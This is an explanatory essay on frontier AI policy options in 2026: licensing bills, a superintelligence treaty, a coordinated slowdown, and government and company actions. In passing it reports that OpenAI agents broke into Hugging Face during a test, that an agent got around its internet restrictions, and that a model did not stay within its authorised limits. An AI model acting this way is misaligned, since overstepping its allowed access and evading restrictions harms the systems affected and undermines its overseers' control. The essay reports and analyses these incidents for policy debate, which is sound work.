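If a company withholds a dangerous model, it delays access to the model's abilities only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has them. Open-weight models trail the best models by about four months overall. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months on security tasks, based on two Chinese models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if restrictions delay access by only a few months, governments should urgently use that time to build resilience.

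Whether four months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose they need 30 days with a new model to find the serious flaws in widely used software, maintainers need 60 days to write fixes, and hospitals need another 60 to install them. The whole process then takes 150 days, so a four-month lag ends about 30 days too early, while a seven-month lag leaves about two months to spare. Paying for more maintainers could make up the missing 30 days, so spending on resilience makes a restriction more useful. In Project Glasswing, maintainers could not keep up with the flaws that Anthropic reported.

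A head start of a few months helps less in biology, where defenders may need new vaccines or laws. But if companies always give defenders access to each new model first, defenders stay about four months ahead for as long as the lag lasts.

The lag could shrink suddenly if someone found a much cheaper way to train models. It could grow if companies prevented distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Willison quotes Anthropic calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and saying that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

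### The case for licensing

Supporters of licensing argue that officials must check a model before a company uses or releases it, because fines and lawsuits come too late if an accident is unrecoverable or costs more than the company could pay.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before they were used internally.

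Testing before internal use matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not working for customers. But they broke in during a test, so evaluators would also have to make sure that companies test models safely.

The SAFE AI Act would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the blogger Ben Lorica doubts that officials could define what they were banning. He asks whether an agent that improved a training program, or ran experiments and chose the best results, would count as self-improvement. AI companies do such things every day, so a broad definition would stop much ordinary work, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid.

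Regulators may also struggle to keep up with AI, which Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) call the pacing problem in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*. Regulators tend to act after harm has occurred, and they know less than developers. They also have to classify systems whose risks change with use, such as a customer-service chatbot that someone starts using for mental health advice. Currie and colleagues still want rules written specifically for AI, because they think general legal principles are no longer enough.

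Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. AISI estimated in February that the length of security tasks AI can do was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continued, AI could do tasks about 14 times as long by the end of those 18 months. However, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions to say where they would stop. Someone who wants licences for frontier models may soon need to support restrictions on open-weight models too, and perhaps on the movement of researchers between countries. The demand is reasonable, but Congress could meet it by writing the limits into the law.

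The SAFE AI Act would also apply a more ordinary remedy by making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to others. Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than trying to assess risks in advance, though victims may find it hard to prove what caused their losses. Hugging Face would not have had that difficulty, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

### The case for a treaty

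Miotti doesn't think a licence can make superintelligence safe. He argues that AI's abilities are growing much faster than researchers' understanding of how to control them, and cites Amodei's estimate that people understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside a model. Even if one company solved the problem, another company or country could build an uncontrolled system unless governments stopped it. He therefore wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban, with inspections, sanctions and export controls against anyone who breaks it.

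A treaty would have to specify what it bans. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to develop a model. Inspectors can measure computing power more easily than intelligence, but better algorithms achieve the same result with less of it. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and about 400 in five. Satellites can spot a project that uses 100,000 chips but probably not one that uses 400, so the limit would have to keep falling and inspections would have to become more intrusive. Miotti accepts that monitoring may become impossible, perhaps within a few years, and argues that governments must therefore act now.

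The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a similar treaty that would also restrict research. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish harmless AI projects from dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that some governments might reject a ban, and argue in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the others would then have to enforce it strictly. Doing so against a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, so a supporter of the treaty has to believe that superintelligence is more dangerous than risking such a war.

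In a reply in Persuasion, a writer who has worked with computers since the early days of programming argues that Miotti's premises are false. He thinks that intelligence is too subjective to measure and that self-improvement will level off, as most processes do. He also warns that a ban on superintelligence could prevent AI from helping people make vaccines or cope with climate change. The ban need not affect a model that designs vaccines, but it might if governments enforced it by limiting computing power.

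The author still wants independent experts to test and approve the more powerful AI systems. The dispute over a treaty can therefore hide how much the two sides agree about checking models before release.

A prohibition on superintelligence has support well beyond AI researchers. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter calling for one. Miotti notes that the supporters included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban in American law. Public support makes a treaty more feasible, but it can't solve the problem of verifying compliance.

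### The case for a coordinated slowdown

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports 1,134 signatures at the launch, and more than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories asked the US government to help develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

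In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

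One company cannot delay AI progress by a year or two on its own. Suppose its rivals are four months behind and keep up their pace. If the leader stops, they reach its present level in four months, so each later ability is delayed by at most four months. Slowing to half speed has the same limit, because the rivals catch up after eight months, when the leader has made what would normally be four months' progress. The delay could be longer if the rivals depend on copying the leader, but a year or two would require most of them to slow down too.

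Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point, when they could have had 3 by slowing down.

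But if racing alone is dangerous enough for the winner too, its value might fall from 4 to 2. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do so, and companies would mainly need a way to check on one another, which Amodei's outside evaluators could provide. If the original figures are more accurate, they need a government that can punish a company for racing.

Critics doubt that Amodei should be the one to propose the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so an agreement to slow down could protect its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead that even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate and that its success drives other companies to race.

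Supporters also mean different things by slowing down. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would do little about agents that escape during training or tests.

The largest obstacle to a slowdown is political. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". China has some reason for suspicion, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from it. Those controls would make it harder for China to overtake companies that slowed down, but they may also make China less willing to slow down itself.

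### What governments have done

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models have had legal duties since August 2025, with additional ones for the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to fine providers that break these rules since August 2026, but it does not appear to have fined anyone yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

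American states have moved ahead of Congress. Tam summarises the main laws in *United States*. California's law, in force since January 2026, makes large AI companies publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are binding, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they do and follow procedures, which is much less restrictive than controlling how fast they develop AI.

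The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, but in December the administration set deadlines for it. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a Russian state news report, quotes a White House statement that the companies will have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to publish a timetable for monitoring whether models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Auditors could uncover failures like OpenAI's, but under the accord nobody can legally force a company to act on their findings.

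The United States and China also announced an AI dialogue in September. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) describes further talks and a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could prevent one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but the dialogue does not limit what either country builds.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
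|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Yes | The Commission can impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Annual audits start in 2028 |
| US export controls on Anthropic's models | Yes | Imposed in June and lifted within weeks |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Not yet | Before Congress or in draft |
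| White House accord | No | Deadlines in December and January |
| US–China dialogue | No | Talks and an incident channel |

### What companies have done

Companies have stopped work when their own systems failed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped most training and use of its most capable models with software tools. It said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says OpenAI also abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

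These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so voluntary restraint can be real. But OpenAI chose when to stop and can choose when to start again. Anthropic's record shows how competition can weaken such commitments. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company dropped that promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are consistent if he thinks a pause is useful only when rivals join it, but the dropped promise shows why outsiders might want a rule that companies can't rewrite.

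Such rules may become easier to pass. AP reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But lawmakers still disagree about whether federal law should override state laws, and Trump opposes measures that could hold the industry back.

### Choosing policies under both descriptions

Some policies make sense under either description, so governments can act before settling the whole dispute. In their November 2025 statement in Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* agreed that the law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures. They also wanted independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. All five opposed giving current AI systems autonomous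 control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also considered rapid AI self-improvement in secret dangerous, though they disagree about whether it is likely.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. These are good tests for choosing what to do first, but they can't be the only ones. Buying fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down. Likewise, someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely can reasonably accept policies that will look wasteful if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

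The table compares the main policies on that basis.

| Policy | If AI proves normal | If AI proves a new threat | Did both camps endorse it in November 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, independent audits and whistleblower protection | Helps regulators learn from failures at modest cost | Gives earlier warning, but cannot stop a dangerous system alone | Yes |
| Technical expertise in government | Improves ordinary regulation | Necessary for any stronger measure | Yes |
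| Research on alignment and other ways to control AI | Makes products more reliable | Essential, though it may not succeed in time | Yes |
| No autonomous AI control of critical systems | Prevents serious accidents, with some loss of efficiency | Reduces the power a misaligned system starts with | Yes |
| Watching for secret self-improvement | Costs little and may find nothing | Could give governments time to act | Yes |
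| Spreading AI through the economy | Brings most of the benefits and helps defenders | Helps defenders, but may increase dependence on unsafe systems | Yes, without rushing |
| Security testing for hospitals and screening of DNA orders | Reduces harm from any attacker | Helps against misuse, but less against a superintelligence | Not specifically |
| More competition and open-weight models | Avoids concentrated power and shared flaws | Makes dangerous systems harder to contain | No |
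| Early access for defenders before release | Useful for a few months at a time | Useful against misuse, but does not cover accidents in the laboratory | No |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Slow some rivals and reduce trade | Buy time and make a wider agreement easier to enforce | No |
| Licences for frontier models | Delay products and may protect large companies | Allow officials to stop a dangerous model, if they recognise it | No |
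| Coordinated slowdown | Delays benefits and may protect the leaders | Gives safety research more time if most rivals join | No |
| Treaty banning superintelligence | Costly to enforce and could block useful research | Could prevent the worst outcome, but a single violation might defeat it | No |
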